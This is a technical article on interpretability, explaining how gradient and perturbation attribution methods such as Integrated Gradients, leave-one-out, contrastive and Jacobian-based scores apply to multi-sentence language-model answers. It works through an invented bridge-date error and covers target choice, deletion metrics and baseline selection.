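# Gradient and perturbation attribution over long language-model answers: technical obstacles

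## What do attribution methods compute, and why is a long answer harder than a single prediction?

Attribution methods score how much each piece of a language model's input contributed to a chosen piece of its output, and the set of scores is called an attribution. A piece may be a whole sentence or a single token, which is a word, word fragment or punctuation mark that the model processes as a unit. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, networks that assign one label to an input, such as "goldfish" to a photograph. Many people now want to use them on answers that run to several sentences or pages. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a model summarises a document and states something that appears nowhere in it. Whoever has to fix this needs to know whether the document or the model's own earlier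 words led it to make that statement.

Take a small invented case. A model receives a prompt with two sentences:

- P1: "Ines Marlow designed the Alder Bridge in 1931."
- P2: "The bridge opened in 1934, and the first tram crossed it that year."

It answers in three:

- S1: "The Alder Bridge is the work of Ines Marlow."
- S2: "It opened in 1931."
- S3: "It was therefore three years old when the first tram crossed it in 1934."

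S2 is wrong because 1931 is the year of the design. The token "1931" is the error onset, the first token at which the answer goes wrong. S3 contains a knock-on error, a later mistake that follows from an earlier one. The subtraction is correct, but the bridge was new when the tram crossed it. A useful explanation of this answer would show separately where "1931" and "three" came from.

### How a model produces a token

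The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates the vector at each position by adding a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the text. After the last layer, a linear map produces the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation.

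The system picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix, the part of the answer before token $t$. The factor for "1931" in S2 depends on P1, P2, all of S1 and the words "It opened in". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Any of these numbers can serve as the target score, the single number an attribution explains, and different choices can produce different attributions.

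### Gradient methods

The gradient of the target score with respect to an input tells how fast the score changes when that input changes by a tiny amount. A token cannot change by a tiny amount, but its embedding can. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, accordingly take gradients at the embeddings and then combine the dimensions into one score per token. (Captum is a widely used software library for attribution.)

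The plain gradient method often reports the length of the gradient vector at each token. This length measures sensitivity but has no sign, so it cannot distinguish tokens that support the output from tokens that work against it. Gradient times input instead takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. The result is a signed, first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding were reduced to zero, assuming the score changes linearly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that gradient times input equals the next method, Integrated Gradients, run with a single step.

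Scores in a deep network rarely follow a straight line. They can flatten out, for instance, so that the gradient at the real input is close to zero although a large change would matter a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with this. The method chooses a baseline $x'$, a stand-in for "this input is absent", and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, collecting the gradient on the way:

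$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the target score, $A_i$ is the attribution to input dimension $i$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a vector of zeros as the baseline, which causes its own problems.

The attraction of the formula is completeness. The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the target score on the real input and on the baseline:

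$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. In the same way, the small changes in height along a road add up to the difference in height between its ends. Suppose the log-probability of "1931" is −0.5 with the real input and −6.5 with the baseline. The scores then total 6.0, and we can calculate P1's share of that total.

In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps (20 to 300, according to Sundararajan and colleagues), and the error can be large. Nguyen measured this error on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Over 60 questions, the median error was 56% of the score change at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. As the input moves along the path, the router switches between sub-networks, which causes jumps in the output that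 the gradients don't capture. When Nguyen froze the router at its choices for the real input, the median error was 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200. Completeness holds for the exact integral of a sufficiently smooth function, so anyone who relies on it for a particular model should check that the attributions add up to the score change.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward from the output, but it uses modified backpropagation rules. Ferrando and colleagues describe these rules as splitting the score among components at every layer while keeping the total constant. Experiments on long answers often use AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention, as a point of comparison.

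### Perturbation methods

The other family changes the input and runs the model again. In its simplest form, leave-one-out, the attribution to a piece of input is the drop in the target score when the baseline replaces that piece:

$$A_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with piece } i \text{ replaced})$$

To score P1 for the wrong date, we blank out P1, leave P2 and the answer unchanged, and recompute the log-probability of "1931" after "It opened in". If it falls from −0.5 to −4.0, P1's score is the difference, 3.5. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) tests several methods, including one of this kind that overwrites one sentence at a time with end-of-sequence tokens, the markers that normally close a text.

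Perturbation methods need only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. They measure how the output actually changes, whereas a gradient extrapolates from a slope. However, Miglani and colleagues warn that a prompt with a piece removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the output means little. They also note that replacing pieces one at a time can miss how they work together.

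A toy function from Sundararajan and colleagues illustrates this second problem. The score is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, so it rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path and only changes in $x_1$ affect the score. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, because setting either to zero brings the score to zero. These attributions add up to 2, twice the change they should explain. Shapley values average the effect of adding each input over all possible orders, which gives each input 1/2.

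All of these answers are arithmetically correct. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring the Integrated Gradients answer to the even split is somewhat subjective. Something similar can happen in the bridge example, where calculating "three" in S3 requires both an opening year and a tram year. Two methods may divide the credit for "three" differently even though both describe the same model accurately.

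### The deletion test

Because the methods disagree, researchers usually compare them with the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored inputs first and measures how fast the target score falls. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used it on image classifiers. They masked pixels in order of importance, plotted the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and took the area under the curve. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the model relies on, the curve drops early and the area is small, so lower is better. RISE was originally the name of their attribution method, but work on language models now uses it for the test score.

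*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear version for text. It overwrites the top-ranked prompt tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps and, after each step, recomputes the log-probability of the same stored answer. It then rescales the results so that the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0. RISE is the area under the curve of these rescaled scores across the steps.

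RISE depends only on the order of the attribution scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, showed that adding the same constant to every attribution score leaves the RISE score unchanged, even though this gives credit to inputs that have no effect. Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), adds a penalty at each step equal to the gap between the share of the target score that remains and the share of the attribution that remains. Lower is again better in the deletion version.

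An invented example shows how RISE and MAS differ. Suppose the target is S1, and its rescaled score falls from 1 to 0.1 when P1 is removed and to 0 when P2 is removed as well. An attribution that ranks P1 first gets a RISE of 0.30. If removing P2 alone would leave the score at 0.9, the opposite ranking gets 0.70. Two attributions that both rank P1 first get the same RISE of 0.30, even if one gives P1 and P2 shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.55 and 0.45. MAS is 0.30 for the first but 0.475 for the second, because the second gives P2 a share of 0.45 although removing P2 lowers the score by only 0.1.

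These numbers depend heavily on the task. With Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues report a RISE of 0.0275 for their own method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and 0.4286 when the model had to retrieve eight items from a long text. A RISE value is therefore mainly useful for comparison with another method's value on the same task and model.

### From one output to dozens

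Suppose a classifier read P1 and P2 and returned the label "engineering". If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt has 24 tokens, and the explanation of the label is a list of 24 scores, one per token.

The answer about the bridge has 30 tokens by the same count, and the model predicted each of them separately. Walker and Ewetz describe each step as a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time. Any method for classifiers can therefore explain any single step. But the number of inputs to score rises from 24 for the first token of S1 to 53 for the last token of S3. Explaining all 30 steps produces 1,155 scores, and 435 of them are for the answer's own earlier tokens.

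Those lists can disagree. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt that described Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and broke off just before a list of his hobbies. They used Shapley values to explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The city scored +1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. It pushed the model towards golfing and away from the other two hobbies, which a single total for the whole continuation would have hidden. An explanation of the complete answer about the bridge would likewise mix the causes of one wrong date with the causes of the many correct words.

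Unlike a classifier's label, a generated token becomes an input to later computation, and Nguyen treats this double role as the central difference from the classifier setting. The wrong "1931" is the fourteenth token of the answer, so it is the output to explain at step 14 and an input from step 15 on. When the model predicts "three", it has 42 earlier tokens available, including the correct "1934" in P2 and its own incorrect "1931" in S2. An attribution for "three" that gives a high score to the "1931" in S2 may be accurate about that step, but it does not explain why the model wrote "1931". The question of how to treat such credit does not arise with classifiers.

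Both families, as described here, score an answer that has already been written. They don't show what the model would have written from another prompt. With P1 blanked out, the model might never have mentioned 1931, but leave-one-out still measures the probability of the exact words in S2. Nguyen therefore treats rescoring the original answer and generating a new one as separate questions. Fixing the answer also makes comparisons between attribution methods fair. In *Tracing the Evidence*, a study of models that process images and text, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate one response per example and use it for every method they test.

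Longer answers also take more computation to explain. Integrated Gradients with 20 steps needs 20 gradient computations to explain one token. Explaining every token separately takes 600 for the bridge answer and 100,000 for an answer of 5,000 tokens, and each of those 100,000 runs over a longer input. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the time to explain a single generation of 5,000 tokens at more than ten hours. Explaining one summed score for a whole passage takes much less computation, but it loses the token-by-token detail that would separate "1931" from the correct words around it.

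## Which output token, and which score for it, should be explained?

An attribution explains one number, so an analyst who wants to know where the wrong date in the bridge answer came from has to choose which number to explain. The analyst could explain the score for the error onset "1931" alone, for every token of S2, or for the whole answer, or the difference between the model's scores for "1931" and the correct "1934".

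The error onset, the earliest generated token at which the model leaves a correct path, is the narrowest of these targets. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study failures on standard benchmarks. Four language models each proposed a token as the onset, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. Agreement among the models exceeded 86% on every benchmark, counting proposals up to three tokens apart as a match, and the annotators approved more than 86% of the majority choices. A gap of three tokens can matter, though. For example, the token three places before "1931" is "It", which is not an error.

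Other researchers explain a sum over several tokens. When a user gives Captum an output string, Miglani and colleagues use the summed log-probability of its tokens as the default target, but the user can choose another quantity. Liang and colleagues sum over any chosen positions, and in their deletion experiments they score the full response, including the model's reasoning and the end-of-text token. A summed target suits an error spread over a whole sentence, because researchers don't have to decide where the error begins.

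### A specification in five parts

Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports an attribution should state five things, whose initials spell SCOPE: the score, the conditioning (what is held fixed), the output, the generative process and the eligible features. Held fixed means that a piece of text stays in the model's input at its real value but gets no share of the attribution. Eligible features are the pieces that can get a share. Nguyen describes three settings for models that write token by token, and they look like this for the bridge answer:

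| | Local next-token | Prompt-conditioned | Span-level prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "1931" | log-probability of "1931" | summed log-probability of S1 to S3 |
| Held fixed | nothing | S1 and "It opened in" | S1 to S3 |
| Output | "1931" | "1931" | the whole answer |
| Process | token by token | token by token | token by token |
| Eligible features | P1, P2, S1 and "It opened in" | P1 and P2 | P1 and P2 |

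The process is the same in all three columns, but diffusion language models work differently. They refine a whole sequence over many rounds, so there is no next token to explain. An analyst could instead ask in which round "1931" became final.

According to Nguyen, the best setting depends on the purpose of the explanation, so the specification does not determine it. But the specification does show when two attributions disagree only because they measure different things. The first and third settings, for example, may give very different scores for P1, and both may be right.

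### Dilution in summed scores

For leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the attribution for a sum of scores equals the sum of the attributions for each score. If $A_i(t)$ is the attribution of input $i$ for output token $t$, its attribution for a sentence $S$ is

$$A_i(S) = \sum_{t \in S} A_i(t)$$

This makes sums convenient, but a sum mixes the effect on a wrong word with the effects on all the others. Suppose the model had written a longer S2 of twelve tokens: "It opened in 1931 and has carried traffic over the river." Removing P1 lowers the log-probability of "1931" by 2.0. It also lowers the log-probability of each of the other 11 tokens by 0.3, because P1 makes text about a bridge a little easier to predict. The attribution of P1 for the sentence is 2.0 + 11 × 0.3 = 5.3, of which 3.3 (62%) comes from words that are not wrong.

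Dilution can also make a prompt sentence look responsible for an error that it made less likely. P2 gives the correct opening year, so removing it might raise the log-probability of "1931" by 1.0. If removing P2 also lowers the log-probability of each of the 11 other tokens by 0.5, its attribution for the answer sentence is −1.0 + 5.5 = 4.5, nearly as high as P1's. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't help, because it shrinks both totals by the same factor.

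In the hobby example from Miglani and colleagues, the city's three scores add up to only −0.07, although the city affected "golfing" more than any other feature did.

Dilution may affect research that relies on long summed targets. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared the attribution for a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with the attribution for its explanation of that answer. Both targets were summed log-probabilities, and the explanations could run to 400 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B on a set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the two attributions was 0.18 with LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for many perturbed inputs, and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. The paper interprets low agreement as a sign that the explanation draws on different evidence from the answer. But an explanation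 also contains many connecting words that the short answer lacks, and these could lower the correlation even if the decisive evidence were the same.

An analyst can limit dilution by summing over only the tokens that express the wrong fact. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a method that uses second derivatives as well as gradients, supports such short spans by computing scores for each target token and adding them up. The computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to the span's length.

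### Logit, log-probability or probability

After choosing "1931" as the output to explain, the analyst must also choose whether to attribute its logit, its log-probability or its probability. These scores are not interchangeable for attribution, even though all three rank the candidate tokens in the same order.

Nguyen tested this with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, changing only the score. The test used 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, and answers of up to 16 tokens. The rank correlation between the resulting orders of the prompt tokens was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. The average overlap between the five highest-ranked prompt tokens was 60%, 54% and 43% for the same pairs, so switching from log-probability to probability typically replaced more than half of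 the top five.

The reason lies in the softmax. Let $z_k$ be the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Then $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the gradients with respect to the input are

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_k = p_k \nabla \log p_k$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the token's own logit minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients. An input that raises every plausible candidate equally therefore gets a high score for the logit and almost none for the log-probability. (The two terms also nearly cancel when the model is almost certain of its token, which makes the gradient vanish.)

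Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.6, "1934" a probability of 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 together. The word "in" before the date makes any year more likely, while the "1931" in P1 favours only that year. With invented rates of change for the logits, the scores are:

| Input | Change in logit of "1931" | Change in logit of "1934" | Change in other logits | Score for logit | Score for log-probability | Score for "1931" minus "1934" |
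|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" in S2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "1931" in P1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |

Ranking tokens by the derivative of the logit puts "in" first, while ranking them by the derivative of the log-probability puts the "1931" in P1 first. Both derivatives are correct for the same model at the same point.

At any single point, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by a factor of $p_k$, the token's probability, which is the same for every input and can't change the ranking. Integrated Gradients can still rank inputs differently for the two scores, because it adds up gradients along a path and $p_k$ varies along it. Explaining the probability gives little weight to parts of the path where the token is improbable, while explaining the log-probability gives them full weight.

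Nguyen's experiment covers one model, one attribution method and short answers. Some of the disagreement may also come from numerical error, because Integrated Gradients had large approximation errors on this model. Still, the derivation holds for any model with a softmax output, so a published attribution is hard to interpret unless readers know which score it explains.

### One token rather than another

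The last column of the table is for a contrast, which is the score of one token minus the score of another. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced this target for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They observed that a model has to get many things right to predict a word, including part of speech, grammatical number and meaning, and that an ordinary attribution lumps together the evidence for all of them. A contrast cancels the evidence that the two tokens share.

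They call the alternative token the foil. Their contrastive versions of gradient methods replace the gradient of the target's score with the gradient of the difference between target and foil. For leave-one-out, with target $a$, foil $b$ and score $q$, the attribution of input $i$ becomes

$$A_i = [q(a \mid x) - q(a \mid x_{\neg i})] - [q(b \mid x) - q(b \mid x_{\neg i})]$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with piece $i$ removed. If the score is a logit or a log-probability, the choice between them no longer matters, because the normalising term of the softmax is the same for both tokens and drops out: $\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$.

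In the bridge example, "1931" has a log-probability of −0.5 and "1934" has one of −1.2. Suppose blanking out P2 changes these to −0.2 and −5.0. P2's ordinary score for "1931" is then only −0.3, which makes it look almost irrelevant, but its score for "1934" is 3.8. Its contrastive score is therefore −0.3 − 3.8 = −4.1, which shows that P2 strongly favoured the correct year, "1934", and that something else outweighed it.

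In an example from Yin and Neubig, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input gives most of the credit to "from", the word just before the prediction. For the same prediction, the credit moves to "dog" when the method explains why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than the foil "crying", and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

To test whether contrasts find better evidence, they used pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". In each pair, grammar determines which input word should matter, in this case "teenagers". For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive attributions generally matched these words better than ordinary attributions did, and the ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the gain was larger when the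 decisive word was further from the predicted one. This is encouraging for long answers, although the test sentences were short.

They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Leave-one-out gave 63.1%, and its contrastive version 64.6%. These gains are small and came mainly from the cases in which GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word. In those cases, the contrastive versions raised accuracy from 49.8% to 52.3% for gradient times input and from 47.3% to 52.3% for leave-one-out. Guessing would give 50%, so even with contrastive explanations the students could hardly predict the model's errors.

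The result of a contrast also depends on the foil. "Why 1931 rather than 1934?" concerns the choice between two dates in the prompt. "Why 1931 rather than 'the'?" (as in "the spring of 1934") mostly concerns why the model wrote a year at all, and the contribution of the word "in" would no longer cancel. Replacing a foil with a similar one may change little, however. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 possible foils by the evidence that distinguished them from a given target and found that similar foils were often in the same group. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine forms.

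For real errors, finding a suitable foil can be harder than computing the attribution. Tan and colleagues looked for candidates among the likely next tokens of both the failing model and stronger models. They required that replacing the wrong token with the foil lead back to a correct answer, and that the wrong token's logit exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable. The bridge example would fail this second requirement, because 0.6 is only twice 0.3. They found usable pairs for 40.7% of 91 failures in mathematics, 20.8% of 265 in following instructions, 19.6% of 270 in coding and 17.0% of 300 in long tasks for AI agents.

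That is about a fifth of all failures. Tan and colleagues chose these criteria to get clean cases, and looser criteria would keep more. But the AttnLRP attributions they computed were informative for only some of the clean cases. These failures also came from small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the fractions may be different for larger ones.

### Where two years part

So far "1931" has counted as one token. Many models split it. *Date Fragments* (2025) compares how models break up the string "10271606". Llama 3 and GPT models produce groups of three digits, OLMo uses groups of two, and Qwen and Gemma split it into single digits. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise gives 2, 0, 3 and 4 as a typical split of "2034". Applied to the bridge, these patterns give:

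| Grouping | "1931" | "1934" | First difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes | 193, 1 | 193, 4 | second token |
| Twos | 19, 31 | 19, 34 | second token |
| Single digits | 1, 9, 3, 1 | 1, 9, 3, 4 | fourth token |

If the tokenizer splits years into single digits, the wrong year, 1931, and the right one, 1934, share their first three tokens. The error onset is therefore the final "1", and the contrast to explain is between "1" and "4" after "193". An attribution for the first digit would explain only why the model began a year in the second millennium.

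The contrast between the two complete years leads to the same place. The probability of a year is the product of the probabilities of its digits, and the factors for the shared digits cancel in the ratio:

$$\log \frac{p(1931)}{p(1934)} = \log \frac{p(1 \mid 193)}{p(4 \mid 193)}$$

If the foil were 1928, the two years would first differ at the third digit. Their fourth digits would follow different text, so contrasting the complete years would require running the model on both versions.

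Sometimes the correct answer has no token that lines up with the wrong one. The bridge was new when the tram crossed it, so a natural correction of S3 would replace "three years old" with "new". Contrasting "three" with "new" mixes the question of how the model arrived at the number with the question of why it stated an age in years.

### Selecting tokens that depend on the context

When nobody has marked the error, a program can look for tokens worth explaining. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, which works in two steps. It first runs the model on the same output with and without the preceding context and selects the tokens at which the two predicted distributions differ most. It then attributes each selected token to the context, using as the foil the model's own prediction without the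 context but after the same generated prefix, so no human has to supply one.

One of their measures for the first step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\mathrm{ctx}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{ctx}}(v)}{p_{\mathrm{no\,ctx}}(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. In tests on 650 English-to-French translations, this measure identified the tokens that humans had marked as context-dependent at least as well as measures based only on the probability of the chosen token. The share of credit given to the context identified them poorly.

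Selecting tokens first makes sense because a model can get many words right without context. After training on translations with context, one of the models resolved 83% of the ambiguous pronouns in one test set correctly, but only 58% were correct solely because of the context. The other correct pronouns matched the model's general tendencies, such as favoring masculine forms. The second step was less accurate when it started from automatically selected tokens than when it started from human annotations, and results varied a lot between examples.

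Sarti and colleagues also found errors they had not been looking for. A model translated the sports result "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to the time "10:00" in earlier text. Without that earlier text, the model wrote only "26". This resembles the bridge error, in which a number from one sentence of the prompt causes an error in another statement.

However, the method selects words that depend on the prompt, whether or not they are wrong. In the bridge answer, it would probably select both "Ines Marlow" and "1931". It could miss a false date memorized in training, since removing the prompt would barely change the model's prediction. The automatic foil for "1931" would be whatever year the model predicts without the prompt, which need not be 1934. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) extends PECoRe to question answering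 with retrieved documents, where users want to find which documents support each part of an answer, so the method should select correct words that depend on those documents.

### Explaining the whole distribution

Another way to avoid choosing a foil is to explain the whole distribution over the next token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how far a tiny change in an input token can move the model's final internal vector $h$ in a chosen direction $v$:

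$$A_i = \left\lVert v^{\mathsf{T}} \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

The direction determines what the attribution explains. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one token. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $h$. The length of $h$ controls how sharply the distribution peaks, and so how confident the model is. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the whole distribution most. Each method needs only one backward pass.

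Fisher Scope has a close connection to contrasts. If only two tokens $a$ and $b$ are possible, with output vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$, the matrix that measures the sensitivity of the distribution reduces to

$$F = p_a p_b (w_a - w_b)(w_a - w_b)^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Its leading direction is $w_a - w_b$, the direction of the contrast between the two tokens. If "1931" and "1934" were the only serious candidates, Fisher Scope would approximate a contrastive attribution without requiring the correct year. It would not show which year each input supported, because its score is the length of a vector, which has no sign. P1 and P2 could both score highly even though one caused the error and the other opposed it.

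Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. They replaced the highest-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of input tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct token. Fisher or Temperature Scope did significantly better than the best of the older gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-task pairs. One of the other two comparisons was inconclusive, and in the other, Gemma-3 4B on translation, Integrated Gradients did better, scoring −1.34 against −1.20 for Fisher Scope (lower is better).

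Methods without a target token did surprisingly well on a test that measures one token, though the margins were often small, such as −1.32 against −1.28 for the smallest Llama model on last words. The test used correct tokens, so it does not show how well these scores identify the cause of a wrong one.

### Models that return only text

All of these targets require probabilities or internal values, which many commercial services do not provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "scalarizers", functions that turn a text output into a number. Its system, MExGen, removes parts of the input, has the model generate a new answer and uses that answer's similarity to the original as the target score. The similarity measures include the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, BERTScore (which compares texts using a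 language model) and an estimate of whether the original answer implies the new one. For models that do provide probabilities, MExGen uses the average log-probability per token of the original answer.

Log-probability and text-based scores produce rather different attributions. For summaries by the small model DistilBART, the rank correlation between attributions from log-probability and those from the text-based scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.58. For question answering with Flan-T5-Large, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.47. Some text-based scores agreed closely with each other. For example, the correlation between embedding similarity and BERTScore was 0.91 for summarization and 0.88 for question answering.

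Monteiro Paes and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked parts of the input and measured how much the output changed under each score. An attribution usually did best when the same score was used to produce and evaluate it, but log-probability consistently did well, and they recommend it where it is available. Text-based scores can still be useful. With Llama-3-8B, for which they had access only to the output text, MExGen outperformed an existing Shapley-based tool on all three datasets, most clearly on question answering, where it scored 56.4 against 38.5 (higher is better).

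In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought attributions based on BERTScore explained a summary better than those based on log-probability, and 35% preferred the log-probability attributions. The survey measured only how convincing the explanations looked, since participants could not observe what the model relied on.

Text similarity is probably too coarse a score for explaining a single wrong date. If removing P1 changed S2 to "It opened in 1934", the error would be gone, but similarity to the original would stay high because most of the sentence would be the same. Similarity could fall further if the model instead kept the wrong year and rephrased everything else. An analyst with access only to text could use a narrower scalarizer that returns 1 if the new answer gives 1931 as the opening year and 0 otherwise. Its average over repeated answers would estimate how often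 the model makes this mistake with each part of the prompt removed.

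## What should stand in for a missing piece of input?

Every attribution compares the real input with an alternative, even if the alternative is unstated. An analyst who suspects that P1 caused the wrong date in the bridge answer could blank out the whole sentence or change only its year, so that P1 reads "Ines Marlow designed the Alder Bridge in 1928." In the leave-one-out example, blanking P1 lowered the log-probability of "1931" by 3.5, which was the sentence's score. If changing only the year lowered that log-probability from −0.5 to −6.0, the year would score 5.5.

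A part can score higher than the whole because the two comparisons measure different effects. Blanking P1 tests whether the sentence mattered by removing the designer, the bridge and the year together, so the model has to find a date elsewhere. Changing the year tests whether that particular year mattered, but it also puts a rival date into the prompt for the model to copy. The change to 1928 is more informative for tracing a wrong date, because blanking can't separate the year's effect from that of the rest of the sentence. Blanking may be better for choosing which sentences to show a reader as sources.

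### Baselines for a single token

The oldest baseline for text is the zero embedding, a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues found that it worked well and suggested that this is because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a vector of length zero would represent a word with no importance. They also admitted that it is not a valid input. No token has an embedding of all zeros, whereas a black image is still an image. They advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. This check works for probabilities but not for log-probabilities, because a log-probability of zero means certainty.

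The padding token, which fills out short texts so they can be processed alongside longer ones, is a real entry in the vocabulary. However, Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that its embedding is not trained, so it could be close to some words and far from others by chance. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that training does change it. On either account, the model has not learned to treat padding as missing text.

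Encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole text in both directions, have a token for missing text because they learn by guessing words hidden by a mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu fed a model inputs made only of baseline tokens. At a length of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for mask tokens and 1.12 for padding, so the mask came much closer to the neutral score that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

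Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of stand-in affects the attributions in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted artificial tokens into movie reviews and online comments, set the labels by a rule based on those tokens, and trained classifiers that followed the rule almost perfectly. A good attribution should therefore rank the inserted tokens first. For BERT, Integrated Gradients on the logit found on average 65% of the inserted tokens with a mask baseline, 44% with zeros and 36% with padding, across nine combinations of dataset and rule. The choice mattered much less for the LSTM, an older kind of network, with averages from 82% to 88%.

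The same test suggests caution about baselines in general. On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations, so taking 100 or even 1,000 steps along the path did not improve precision. Attribution by the length of the plain gradient, which needs no baseline, found at least 87% of the tokens in every combination.

Other choices are less common. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists the average of all input embeddings as an option for the encoder RoBERTa. This average doesn't represent a word either, though it lies in the middle of the word embeddings. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space. Walker and Ewetz replace prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. These are also real tokens, but in training they usually separate unrelated documents,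 so a row of them in the middle of a prompt may weaken the influence of everything before it, including sentences the analyst meant to leave alone.

### Why decoder-only models make the choice harder

Most chat models are decoder-only, meaning they process text from left to right and learn to predict the next token. They usually have no trained mask token. Enguehard recommends padding for such models, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend zeros or padding, but neither tested this advice on a decoder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a decoder never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Zeros remain common, however. For example, *Noiser* (2025) uses them for Integrated Gradients when comparing attribution methods on large language models.

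*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids the problem by changing the model. Its diffusion model learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the mask represents "no information here", as it does in BERT. This gives Integrated Gradients a meaningful starting point. However, the points between the mask and a real word are blends that the model never saw in training, because training replaces whole tokens. The solution also doesn't help someone who has to explain an answer from an existing decoder.

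### The path between baseline and input

Halfway along its path from a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the model an input that no text produces, with the embeddings of "1931", "Marlow" and every other token multiplied by one half.

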